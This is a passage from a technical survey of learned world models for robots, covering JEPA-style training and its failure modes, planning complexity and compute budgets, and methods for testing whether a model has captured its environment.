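Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, use a slowly updated target encoder. They remove patches from a video clip x and have the predictor estimate the latent vectors of the missing patches. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip y and supplies the correct vectors. The loss is

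‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁,

where Δ marks the missing positions. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training does not adjust the second encoder to reduce the error. Its weights θ̄ instead follow the main encoder's weights θ:

θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ.

With a momentum of m = 0.999, for example, each update moves the target encoder's weights 0.1% of the way towards the main encoder's. The main encoder therefore cannot make its task easier by quickly pulling the targets towards its predictions. The method steers training away from collapse but does not rule it out, because a constant output would still have zero loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to analyse.

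This approach nevertheless works at a large scale. Assran and colleagues trained encoders of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 point, and increasing the encoder's size from 300 million to a billion parameters raised it by 1.5 points. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot video paired with actions. They computed part of the predictor's loss on two-step rollouts to reduce the build-up of errors.

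V-JEPA 2-AC was tested on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Given an image of the goal, it moved the gripper to within 4 cm of the target position. It could also pick up objects and place them elsewhere, but only if people supplied two intermediate goal images.

### LeWorldModel's regulariser

Maes and colleagues replaced the second encoder with a penalty, SIGReg, that has a clear mathematical meaning. For each batch of latent states, their model LeWM does the following:

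1. It picks 1,024 random directions in the latent space.
2. It projects all the latents onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
3. It measures how far each list is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, using a standard statistical test.
4. It averages the 1,024 results, multiplies the average by a weight λ (0.1 by default) and adds it to the prediction error.

A constant encoder fails badly because every list is just one number repeated. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, latents that match the bell curve in every direction also match it in all dimensions together.

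LeWM has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It has one setting to tune, λ, while PLDM, an earlier model that trains its encoder and predictor together, has six. LeWM's success rate on the block-pushing task was 18% higher than PLDM's. Its results on the two-room task were weaker, possibly because so little varies there that it is hard for the encoder's outputs to follow a bell curve across all 192 dimensions.

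In one test, run in three environments, Maes and colleagues either moved an object abruptly to a random place or suddenly changed its colour. The model's prediction error rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments, but not after the colour changes. The latent may still have recorded the colours, since the test measured only prediction error. But a system that relies on prediction error to detect danger could easily miss a warning light turning red.

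### A collapse that passes the test

SIGReg rules out an encoder that gives every frame the same vector, but it still allows one that gives the same vector to every frame within a recording. Suppose every training video comes from a different kitchen. The encoder can give each kitchen its own vector, distribute these vectors along a bell curve, and ignore everything that moves. The predictor can then copy its input, which minimizes both the prediction error and SIGReg's penalty.

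Zhang and colleagues prove that no penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of latents, and not on their order in time, can exclude this solution. They also observed the problem on DROID, a collection of robot videos in which the scene changes between recordings. Differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the variation in the latents, compared with 28% in a simulated task with a fixed scene.

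The team kept latents from staying constant within a recording by adding inverse dynamics, which trains the model to predict the robot's action from its latents. A constant latent contains no information about which action the robot took. With actions scaled to a variance of 1 and unrelated to the scene, the action error is then at least 1, which adds at least 50 to the training loss at a weight of 50. The team scored plans from 0% for leaving the arm still to 100% for following the human operator's path exactly. Plans scored near or below 0% without inverse dynamics and reached 31% with it.

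SIGReg was still necessary with inverse dynamics. Without it, the latents effectively used only 1 to 14 of their 384 dimensions, and planning failed at every inverse-dynamics weight tested. Yuan and colleagues, however, trained successfully with inverse dynamics and no such penalty. They reasoned that if the latents became identical, the model would have to predict different actions from the same input, which is impossible. The results may differ because their tasks were simpler and their system has no forward predictor whose error a collapse could reduce.

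### Unstable modes

A model can also predict perfectly while losing the one fact a controller needs. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small disturbance keeps growing unless someone corrects it, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on end. Take a system with two quantities and one action a:

uₜ₊₁ = 1.2uₜ + aₜ and sₜ₊₁ = 0.5sₜ + aₜ.

If the encoder keeps only s, the predictor can forecast the next latent exactly. If s also follows a bell curve, rescaling it satisfies SIGReg. But with no action, a disturbance of 0.01 in u grows to about 91 in 50 steps, and the latent state does not reflect it.

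Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that, for some linear systems, an encoder can minimise both prediction error and SIGReg while discarding every unstable mode. They also prove that, under standard conditions, a controller that receives only the latent state can stabilise a linear system if and only if every unstable mode remains detectable.

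Toso and colleagues address this by reconstructing all the actions in a window of H steps from the window's first and last latent states. In the example, reconstructing a single step does not help, because a₀ = s₁ − 0.5s₀ can be computed from s alone. Over two steps, s₂ = 0.25s₀ + 0.5a₀ + a₁, so the action pairs (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) lead to the same s₂ and cannot be distinguished from s alone. They have different effects on u, so they can be distinguished from a latent that contains both s and u. They prove that, if the training actions are varied enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within H steps.

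They tested this on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, using a simple feedback controller based on a local linear approximation of the learned model. The controller succeeded in 0% of trials with SIGReg and 100% with action reconstruction. But planners that searched over action sequences and kept replanning succeeded in 90–100% of trials even with SIGReg. The SIGReg latents had therefore kept enough information to balance the pole, and the linear approximation caused the controller to fail.

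Results for a walking robot were clearer. It moved 9.15 metres on average with action reconstruction and under 0.7 metres with either SIGReg model. A planner that used the true physics moved it 14.43 metres.

This guarantee does not cover dangers that the robot's actions cannot influence. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, explain why losing such information matters for safety. If a safe and an unsafe state share a latent, a filter that reads only the latent must treat any proposed action the same way in both.

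### H-JEPA's levels

H-JEPA stacks several latent-prediction models, with LeWM as level 1. Each higher level encodes the latents of the level below and predicts twice as far ahead per step, so one step at level 3 spans four steps at level 1. Each level has its own prediction error and SIGReg penalty. To plan, the top level searches for a coarse route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. The process repeats until level 1 chooses the movements.

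In a maze that a four-legged robot has to cross, the success rate rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. Zhang and colleagues also tested a hierarchy whose levels all shared one latent space. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this hierarchy, so separate latent spaces helped in addition to longer steps. The two designs performed about equally on a four-room task and the block-pushing task.

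The planner also strongly affects such scores. *WARP-JEPA* (November 2026) keeps a trained hierarchy fixed and adds networks that propose plans. In the same maze, this raised the success rate of a three-level model from 58.7% to 80.7%.

H-JEPA's higher levels kept the robot's location but lost the positions of its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. Losing such details makes it easier to plan a route, but the higher levels could lose the warning light too. The top level could keep a light that stays on for minutes, but one that flashes briefly and unpredictably may be represented only at level 1, the lowest. A safety check should therefore read level 1 or the camera itself.

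### Making distances match travel time

A planner that minimises the latent distance to the goal needs that distance to reflect how hard it is to get there. Hauri and colleagues aim for commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back. For example, a row of 11 spots might bend around a wall so that its two ends almost touch. Spots next to each other in the row have a commute time of 20 steps, but the commute time between the ends is 200 steps because the walk has to go all the way round the wall.

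Their model predicts the displacement Δ = z′ − z between successive latents and minimises

E[‖Δ − T(z, a)‖² + β‖T(z, a)‖²] − (γ/2) ln|Σ|.

The β term penalises large predicted displacements, which keeps successive states close together. |Σ| measures the volume the latents fill. If they collapse in any direction, the volume falls to zero and the penalty becomes infinite.

Hauri and colleagues prove that squared latent distances become proportional to commute times when the dynamics are deterministic and reversible and the predictor is fully trained. This proportionality requires slowly changing features to have more variance than fast ones, whereas SIGReg pushes all directions towards the same variance. Their model matched or outperformed LeWM on several goal-reaching tasks with half the parameters.

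The assumption of reversibility limits its use for safety. Commute time is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish spilling hot oil, which is easy, from getting the oil back into the pan, which is impossible.

### The dispute over generating images

LeCun argues for predicting in latent space. The main reason, given by Assran and colleagues (including LeCun), is that a model that generates pixels has to devote effort to unpredictable details such as the position of each blade of grass. LeCun also chairs AMI Labs, the company behind H-JEPA. In lecture slides, AMI Labs (2026) adds that agents should use a world model to predict the results of actions and search for actions that achieve a task. This is a good reason to have a world model, but not to prefer latent prediction, because some agents already plan with video generators.

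*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It pairs frozen encoders trained with different targets with the same kind of small predictor, then tests each pair on opening a drawer and closing a door. When the input images were degraded, only the encoder trained by latent prediction still supported planning.

On the other side, Zhu Jun, founder of the video-generation company Shengshu, told 科技日报 that interaction and action build on generating worlds. Zhu compares this to people forming a basic picture of the world before refining their movements, and argues that internet video teaches facts, such as that cups do not float upwards. The argument about internet video supports learning from video more than generating it, since V-JEPA 2 also learned from internet video without generating it.

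A stronger argument is that the image is a fixed target from outside the model, so a constant encoder cannot reconstruct it, and every visible detail has at least some influence on training. People can also look at the output. Generation has practical results too, since an agent that practised only inside Dreamer 4 found diamonds in the real game. LeCun co-authored two of the clearest accounts of what latent prediction can lose, one by Toso and colleagues and the other by Zhang and colleagues.

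*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests adding latent prediction to an autoencoder that reconstructs video. World models built on this autoencoder did better on unfamiliar data when they generated each frame in two passes. On familiar data, the effect was mixed for a smaller model and negative for a larger one. Zhang Lihua, whose team built Fysiverse, expects the different approaches to coexist for a while and then merge. The experiments so far use different data, tasks and model sizes, so they do not settle which approach is better in general.

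### Combining targets

The designer can go through the list of distinctions the state must keep and ask which target would protect each one.

| What the designer knows about the fact | Example | Target to include |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's actions change it | A switch cools the cooker, and the light goes out | Inverse dynamics, over a window longer than the delay |
| Ignoring it caused harm in the training data | Fires followed when the robot ignored the light | Reward, or the harm itself |
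| Neither applies, but people can label it | The light belongs to an appliance the robot never touches | A separate output that predicts the label |
| Nobody has identified it in advance | A new appliance has an unfamiliar gauge | Reconstruction, with ample capacity |

When the labeled event is rare, such as a light that is on in 1% of frames, an output that is always "off" is right 99% of the time. The designer should therefore show the model lit frames more often or give errors on them more weight.

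The targets also compete with one another. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) trains a model with four losses: latent prediction, a penalty against collapse (SIGReg), inverse dynamics, and a check that the inferred action leads to the right next state. On DROID, Zhang and colleagues found that they had to increase the inverse-dynamics and SIGReg weights together. With a large inverse-dynamics weight and a small SIGReg weight, plans were barely better than leaving the arm still, and with the opposite imbalance they were worse. So a designer who adds a target for the warning light should retune the other weights, then check that the model still predicts the rest of the kitchen.

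## Working out what a richer model costs

A richer state can require more work in inference (updating the state when an observation arrives), planning (choosing an action) and learning, which takes data as well as computation. Less work in one can mean more in another. A long training run lets Dreamer's encoder update its state in one quick pass. An expert can write a BLOG model without any training run, but BLOG's general inference algorithm is too slow for most applications.

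### What a language can leave unsaid

In the classic account of the conflict, *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue that any system that reasons automatically and correctly must either limit what it can represent or risk unlimited reasoning time.

Levesque and Brachman trace the problem to incomplete knowledge. In their view, the power of the language determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A database with one row per kettle can answer "how many are full?" by counting the matching rows. First-order logic can also express that kettle A or kettle B is full, or that some kettle is full, without specifying which.

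To draw conclusions from an either-or fact, a reasoner may have to work through both possibilities, so each such fact can double the number of cases. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) give an algebra example in which 30 either-or equations lead to 2³⁰, or about a billion, systems of equations.

Adding one operator to a language for defining categories can make it much harder to tell whether one category must include another. Brachman and Levesque (1984) compare two small languages in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*. The smaller language can define "a person whose every friend is a doctor", and the time for the test grows at most with the square of the definitions' length. The larger language adds an operator that narrows a relation, as in "a person whose every male friend is a doctor". Definitions can then encode any statement of propositional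 logic, so no algorithm is likely to perform the test quickly in every case. Brachman and Levesque call the time required "perilously sensitive" to such changes.

### The price of thirty yes-or-no facts

Thirty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible states. A table storing the probability of each state takes 8.6 GB at 8 bytes per entry, and with forty facts it takes 8.8 TB. Time is a bigger problem than memory, because if any of the 2³⁰ states can lead to any other, updating the table once takes about 2⁶⁰ multiplications, or 13 days at a trillion per second.

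The most compact alternative treats the facts as independent and stores 30 probabilities, but it cannot express correlation. Suppose a housemate has filled one of two empty kettles, and the robot doesn't know which, so each is full with probability 0.5. A robot that assumed independence would assign probability 0.25 to both being full and 0.25 to both being empty, although neither is possible.

A chain links each fact to the one before it. The first fact needs one probability, and each of the other 29 needs two (one for each value of the fact before it), for a total of 59. The chain represents the links between neighbours directly, but distant facts can be related only through the facts between them. If each fact is equally likely to be true or false and neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the two ends of the chain have a correlation of only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

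Adding a fact can sometimes reduce the number of probabilities an exact model needs. Suppose the 30 facts record which appliances are running, and a power cut stops them all. The shared power supply links every appliance to every other, which a chain cannot capture exactly. If the state also records whether the power is on, and the appliances are otherwise independent, 1 + 2 × 30 = 61 probabilities are enough for an exact model, even though it has twice as many states.

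The number of possible plans also grows rapidly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan that reacts to each observation must specify an action at 31 points, so there are 2³¹ such plans, or about 2.1 billion. For ten steps there are about 10³⁰⁸. Researchers call this the curse of history. As Dobson, Jog and Shiu explain in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), a planner can avoid it by working with beliefs, which are probabilities over states, instead of histories. But the number of beliefs grows rapidly with the number of states, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. If the planner rounds probabilities to multiples of 0.1, there are 286 possible beliefs over 4 states, 3.3 million over 16 states and about 4 × 10²³ over the 1,024 states that ten facts produce.

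A richer model can also need more data than a robot can collect. To estimate a slip probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, a robot needs 84 fast crossings of a wet floor, or about 420 crossings in all if one floor in five is wet. If the slip probability could depend on any combination of ten yes-or-no facts, the robot would have 1,024 probabilities to estimate. At 84 crossings each, it would need about 86,000 crossings if all the combinations were equally common, and more if some were rarer.

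How much the robot learns from each crossing depends on where it goes. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built an agent that scores a plan by its expected reward plus the information it should provide about the model. The agent started from scratch on four simulated control problems. In its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps and a pole on a cart upright for 89%, more than any of the four methods they compared it with. Without the information terms, it did not reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the problems, even though random actions did. A robot exploring the ways to spill hot oil would need to do so in a simulator, where spills are harmless.

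### What the hardness results assume

Complexity theory describes limits on what better algorithms can achieve. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for solving all such problems. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though solving them may take an enormous amount of time. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that always finishes with the right answer.

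| Problem | Result | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference in a Bayesian network | NP-hard | Networks of any shape |
| Approximate inference, within a fixed error below ½ | NP-hard | Networks of any shape, with probabilities at or near 0 and 1 |
| The best POMDP plan for a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | A known model that lists every state |
| Whether any POMDP policy reaches a given value over an unlimited future | Undecidable | An exact threshold |
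| Whether one first-order sentence follows from others | Undecidable | The full language, including "all" and "some" |

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode any logic puzzle of a standard type. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains both results. In 1997, Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all settings of the variable's parents. The largest ratio between the two must not grow too quickly with the size of the network. In the burglar-alarm model, the chance of an alarm ranges from 0.01 to 0.9, a ratio of 90. A strict rule such as "an empty kettle never produces steam" includes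 a probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite. The strict rules that make a model concise can therefore also make inference hard.

The cost also depends on the shape of the network. Standard exact methods join the variables into overlapping groups and pass information between them. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to keep that size as small as possible. A chain has a treewidth of 1, so its groups have two facts and four combinations. A treewidth of 40 means a group of 41 facts and about 2 trillion combinations. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) notes that the time these methods take grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. It proves that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth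 in polynomial time, unless the widely believed Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) shows that memory probably has to grow exponentially too. Since a variable and its parents must share a group, network designers usually limit the number of parents.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that a planning agent that sees the full state can find the best policy in polynomial time, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden. It also showed that unlimited computation before deployment most likely doesn't help, because the agent would still need too much time or memory while acting. Restricting the agent to policies with a short description makes the problem easier in theory, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small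 Policies* places even this version in a class that contains all of NP.

The undecidability of infinite-horizon planning matters less in practice. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 104 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total. If an error of that size is acceptable, the planner has only a finite problem to solve, though solving it may still be very slow.

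### Why many real problems are easier

A hardness result shows that an algorithm will struggle with some cases, but these may be unlike the ones a robot meets. Levesque and Brachman recognised this but thought it did not help a robot that has to know where its umbrella is before it can act. In 1985 nobody could characterise an average case. Researchers have since identified several properties that make a problem easier, and a designer can check some of them.

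One is informative sensors. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed that a classic proof of hardness uses environments where the agent observes nothing about the hidden state. They instead require that any two different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. If a distance of d between beliefs always produces a distance of at least γd between the distributions of observations, the agent gradually forgets a wrong starting belief. After t steps, the expected error is at most

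(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S,

where S is the number of states. The planner can therefore rely on a window of recent actions and observations, and its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

The guarantee is still far from giving a usable planner. A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and a random one otherwise, has γ = ½. With four states, the formula requires a window of 93 steps to reduce the error to 0.01. With two actions and four observations, there are 8⁹³, or about 10⁸⁴, possible windows. In practice, beliefs may converge much sooner than the bound implies.

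Dobson and colleagues use a weaker requirement. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If a wrist sensor reads "heavy" for 90% of full kettles and 20% of empty ones, a guess from one reading is right at least 80% of the time. Among three readings, at least one guess is right with probability 99.2% or more. The planner cannot identify the correct guesses, so it tracks how likely each past guess is to be the last correct one. This allows planning in quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ, and a designer can efficiently compute the largest ρ a sensor satisfies.

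This property weakens quickly as the hidden part of the state grows. If 30 hidden facts each have a separate sensor that is right 80% of the time, a guess about the whole state is right with probability 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. The planner would need a window of roughly 3,700 steps for a 99% chance that the window contains a correct guess.

Another useful measure is the number of beliefs that an agent can reach, counting nearby ones as the same. Lee, Rong and Hsu (2007), in *What makes some POMDP problems easy to approximate?*, call this the covering number and prove that approximate planning takes time polynomial in it. Facts that the agent can always see and beliefs that rule out most states both help to keep it small. On several small benchmarks, *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* found the covering number a far better guide to difficulty than the number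 of states. So a designer should worry more about adding hidden facts than visible ones. Lee and colleagues also show that planning is still NP-hard when the best policy visits few beliefs but the agent can reach many, unless someone supplies a suitable set of the beliefs that policy visits.

### Cheaper methods and what they give up

A probabilistic circuit computes probabilities with a network of sums and products. Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced an influential version, the sum-product network, in 2011. A circuit for the two kettles, of which exactly one is full, is

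0.5 · [A full] · [B empty] + 0.5 · [A empty] · [B full],

where each bracket is 1 if its content is true and 0 if it is false. To find the probability that A is full, whatever B contains, one replaces both of B's brackets with 1 and gets 0.5. This works because the factors in each product concern different facts, while the terms in each sum concern the same ones. Any question of this kind takes one pass through the circuit, so the time is proportional to the circuit's size. But some distributions need exponentially large circuits, and a belief that starts in a small circuit may outgrow it after a few actions. The designer then has to approximate.

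Lifted inference takes advantage of interchangeable objects. In the Markov logic example with earthquakes and alarms, each unchecked house contributed a factor of 6 with an earthquake and 4 without. For 1,000 houses, a lifted algorithm calculates the result for one house and raises it to the 1,000th power. *Probabilistic Theorem Proving* (Gogate and Domingos, 2016) generalises this by splitting logical formulas into identical parts. It proves that its algorithm can be exponentially faster than an earlier lifted method and is never slower by more than a constant factor. The algorithm requires a finite, known list of objects, so it doesn't cover open universes. Its advantage also shrinks as evidence accumulates, because houses with different histories are no longer interchangeable.

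Sampling replaces a sum over all states with a limited number of random draws. The standard error of a probability p estimated from N independent draws is √(p(1 − p)/N), however many states there are. A thousand draws estimate a slip probability of 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.014. But an accident with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of appearing in none of the thousand draws. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even deciding whether a probability is above zero is NP-hard. If the designer already knows which accident to look for, the system can sample it more often and give those draws less weight to compensate.

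A learned inference network, such as Dreamer's encoder, maps observations directly to an estimate of the state. Suppose an exact update takes a second, the network takes a millisecond, and training it takes ten hours. At ten updates per second, the network saves as much computing time in about an hour of use as its training took. But the designer loses any guarantee about unfamiliar observations. If every heavy kettle in training contained water, the network may assign just as high a probability to water when the kettle is full of descaling fluid.

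Hierarchical models plan in longer steps. Choosing among four actions at each of 16 steps gives 4¹⁶ possible sequences, about 4.3 billion, but choosing among four skills that each last four steps gives only 4⁴ = 256. However, the planner can't plan a change of course partway through a skill and, like H-JEPA's higher levels, it may miss a brief hazard.

### Choosing what to model under a capacity limit

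These methods make a chosen model cheaper to use. Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy address the choice of model itself in *Deciding What to Model* (2022), for an agent that is too limited to learn its whole environment. They use rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses some detail. If M is the unknown environment and M̃ a simplified version, the agent looks for

R(D) = min I(M; M̃), subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D.

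Here I(M; M̃) is the number of bits of information the simplified model M̃ contains about the environment M. The distortion d is the largest squared difference between the two models' Bellman updates over a chosen set of policies and value functions, so a small d means the models are approximately value equivalent. In each episode, the agent samples a possible environment from its current beliefs, samples a simplified version of it, follows the best policy for that version, and updates its beliefs.

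Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a tap runs hot or what colour the pipes are, and each question has two equally likely answers. A complete model takes 2 bits. If only the tap affects value, 1 bit is enough for zero distortion. If being wrong about the tap changes a value by 10, the distortion, measured as squared error, is 100. A designer who allows an average distortion of 10 can let the robot be wrong about the tap 10% of the time, which lowers the minimum to 0.53 bits. The designer can also start from a capacity in bits and find the smallest distortion it allows.

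A limit on the average can allow rare disasters. An error of 100 in an environment with probability 0.001 also contributes 0.001 × 100² = 10, so the same limit would let the robot ignore that environment completely. A designer can set a separate limit for such environments. Computing the best compression is also hard, because the standard algorithm goes through lists of possible models, and for a kitchen those lists are far too long.

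### Measured planning times

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator on the same type of graphics card. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action, and Cosmos took about four minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many candidates, 800 against 80 in each of ten rounds. That is 2 milliseconds per candidate for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC also succeeded more often, so generating images made planning much slower here without improving the plans. Even 16 seconds per action is too slow for tasks that need a quick response, such as stopping a pan from boiling over.

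The planner can matter as much as the model. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, ran four planners with the same LeWM world model on 16 block-pushing scenes:

| Planner | Scenes solved | Total time for planning and encoding images |
|---|---|---|
| Random search (adapted iCEM) | 2 of 16 | 49.3 s |
| Gradient descent (Adam) | 7 of 16 | 218.4 s |
| Chen's small network, which repeatedly adjusts a plan | 8 of 16 | 59.1 s |
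| LePlanner, a larger trained planner | 16 of 16 | 5.7 s |

LePlanner was fast partly because it finished each task in fewer moves. Its time excludes training, and its developers may have trained it on some of these scenes. The random search was also smaller than the one in LeWM's published results, so its two successes don't measure what LeWM can do.

Chen then tested whether extra planning helps. In each of 16 trials, the robot repeated the same first ten moves, and the small network then adjusted the next plan 4, 8 or 12 times. Nine trials succeeded with 4 adjustments, eight with 8, and seven with 12. In one trial whose outcome changed, the plan with 12 adjustments failed and the plan with 4 worked, even though the first had a lower predicted cost (10.3 against 19.7). All the changed outcomes came from a single scene, so the experiment shows that more planning can do harm but not how often.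 In *World-in-World*, by contrast, extra model runs helped.

Chen paused the simulated physics while the planner worked, which flatters slow planners. In a real kitchen, the water keeps heating.

### Setting a budget

In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) reject designing a language around its worst-case performance. They argue that users of a restricted language must invent their own ways to express what it leaves out, which can make reasoning intractable again. They prefer to keep the language expressive, accept incomplete answers, and judge each inference by its usefulness as well as the computation it takes. This approach suits a robot deciding how to arrange the cupboards, but when a check must finish before the robot steps onto a wet floor, it is hard to avoid Levesque and Brachman's demand for a dependable response time.

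The designer can therefore start from the deadline for a decision. Suppose a robot carrying oil moves at 1 metre per second, sees the floor 2 metres ahead and needs half a second to slow down. It has 1.5 seconds to interpret the image and choose a speed. If it spent all of that time on predictions, it could make 750 at 2 milliseconds each, or 5 at 300 milliseconds each. Comparing ten plans would leave 75 of the faster predictions for each plan. Even if the model samples futures correctly, a hazard with a 1% probability has a 47% chance of appearing in none of those 75. The designer would do better to have the model predict the probability of a slip directly.

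The next step is to devote memory and data to the distinctions that matter most. If ten of the 30 facts affect safety and depend on one another, a joint table for those ten has 1,024 entries and takes about 8 kB. Treating the other 20 as independent adds only 20 numbers. The designer should then check that the robot can collect enough examples of each dangerous combination and, where it can't, replace those parts of the table with general rules.

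The designer should set the amount of planning using trials that carry out the plans, because predicted scores can improve while actual results get worse. The designer can increase planning until the success rate stops rising, and measure both average and worst-case decision times on the robot's own hardware.

Some decisions will still take too long. Levesque and Brachman considered a time limit after which the system answers "unknown", but objected that nobody could then specify which questions it would answer. A robot's designer can at least specify what the robot should do when time runs out, such as slow down on a wet floor or switch off an overheating cooker.

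## Testing whether the model has captured the environment

A model that fits the budget may still be wrong about the world. The usual check is to set some recordings aside before training and measure the model's prediction error on them. Low error on this held-out data is weak evidence, because the recordings come from the same places and behaviour as the training data, and most moments in them are easy to predict. The towel robot slips in 6% of its fast crossings, so a model that always predicts "no slip" is right for 94% of them, even though it ignores whether the floor is wet.

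A designer can run a series of harder tests, and a failure at each one points to a different fault.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| One-step error | The model lacks data, capacity or a needed distinction |
| Long rollouts | Small errors grow, or the memory loses facts |
| Probes for known variables | The latent state has lost the variable, or stores it in a form the probe cannot read |
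| Histories that lead to the same state | The model predicts different futures for one situation |
| Interventions | The model has learned what usually happens, whatever the conditions |
| Planning with the model | The model, the planner or the score it optimises is at fault |

### One-step error and long rollouts

One-step error means little without a baseline. In a kitchen, for example, most things stand still, so copying the last frame as the prediction already gives a low error. The designer should compare the model with this baseline and measure the error separately for moments when something changes.

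In a rollout, the model's own predictions become its inputs. If each step enlarges an error by 10%, an error of 0.001 grows to about 0.12 in 50 steps. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, gave it 50 true positions and had it generate the next 50. Its first errors were small, but they grew, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The transformer had trained only on correct histories. Adding random noise to those histories taught it to cope with imperfect inputs and made its orbits much more accurate. So a model with a low one-step error and poor rollouts may need different training rather than a richer state.

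In a random world, even a perfect model's rollout can differ from the recording. If a cup is equally likely to fall into the sink or onto the floor, the rollout will differ from any one recording half the time. The designer has to repeat the experiment and compare how often each outcome occurs in the rollouts and in the recordings.

### What probes can and cannot show

A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a known variable from the latent state. If the probe fails, the encoder may have dropped the variable or stored it in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

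If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Suppose one component of a latent state records a cooker's warning light perfectly, and the transition model gives that component a weight of zero. The probe is always right, but no prediction depends on the light. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that a researcher may be able to use probes to read several descriptions of the state from the same network, but cannot learn from them which one the network uses. The result also depends on how the researcher labels the state. With networks trained on the board game Othello, probe results changed with whether the labels took account of whose turn it was.

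To test whether the model uses a variable, a researcher can alter the component that seems to store it and see whether the predictions change accordingly. The evidence on Othello networks is mixed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites one group that argues that what the probes read is causally connected to how the network functions, and another that found the network's model of the board to be fragmented. Both could be right if the network uses a board representation that probes can read for some moves and shortcuts for others. Researchers must also name a variable before they can probe for it, so probes cannot reveal a hazard nobody has thought of.

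### Comparing histories

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model predicts, without looking inside it. The paper assumes that the environment is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, and a rule that either gives the next state for a state and symbol or rejects the symbol as impossible. For example, a kettle that holds three cups and starts empty has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 cups and the symbols F (add a cup) and P (pour one out). F is impossible at 3 cups, and P at 0.

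Checking one symbol at a time is a poor test of whether a model tracks the amount of water, because F and P are both possible at 1 cup and at 2. In a kettle that held 1,000 cups, a model that always allowed both would be right in 999 of the 1,001 states. Longer sequences can distinguish the states. PP is possible from 2 cups but not from 1, and FF is possible from 1 but not from 2. Any two states of an automaton with no redundant states can be distinguished by some sequence in this way, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

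The boundary between a first and a second state is the set of sequences that are possible only from the first, and that become impossible from the second only at their last symbol. Vafa and colleagues compare the true boundary with the one that the model's predictions imply. They count a sequence as accepted if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. They then run two tests:

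- Sequence compression uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as F and FFP, which both leave 1 cup. The model scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 if it accepts one after the first history that it rejects after the second.
- Sequence distinction uses histories that lead to different states, such as FF (2 cups) and F (1 cup). Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also treats as possible only after the first history. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is possible only then.

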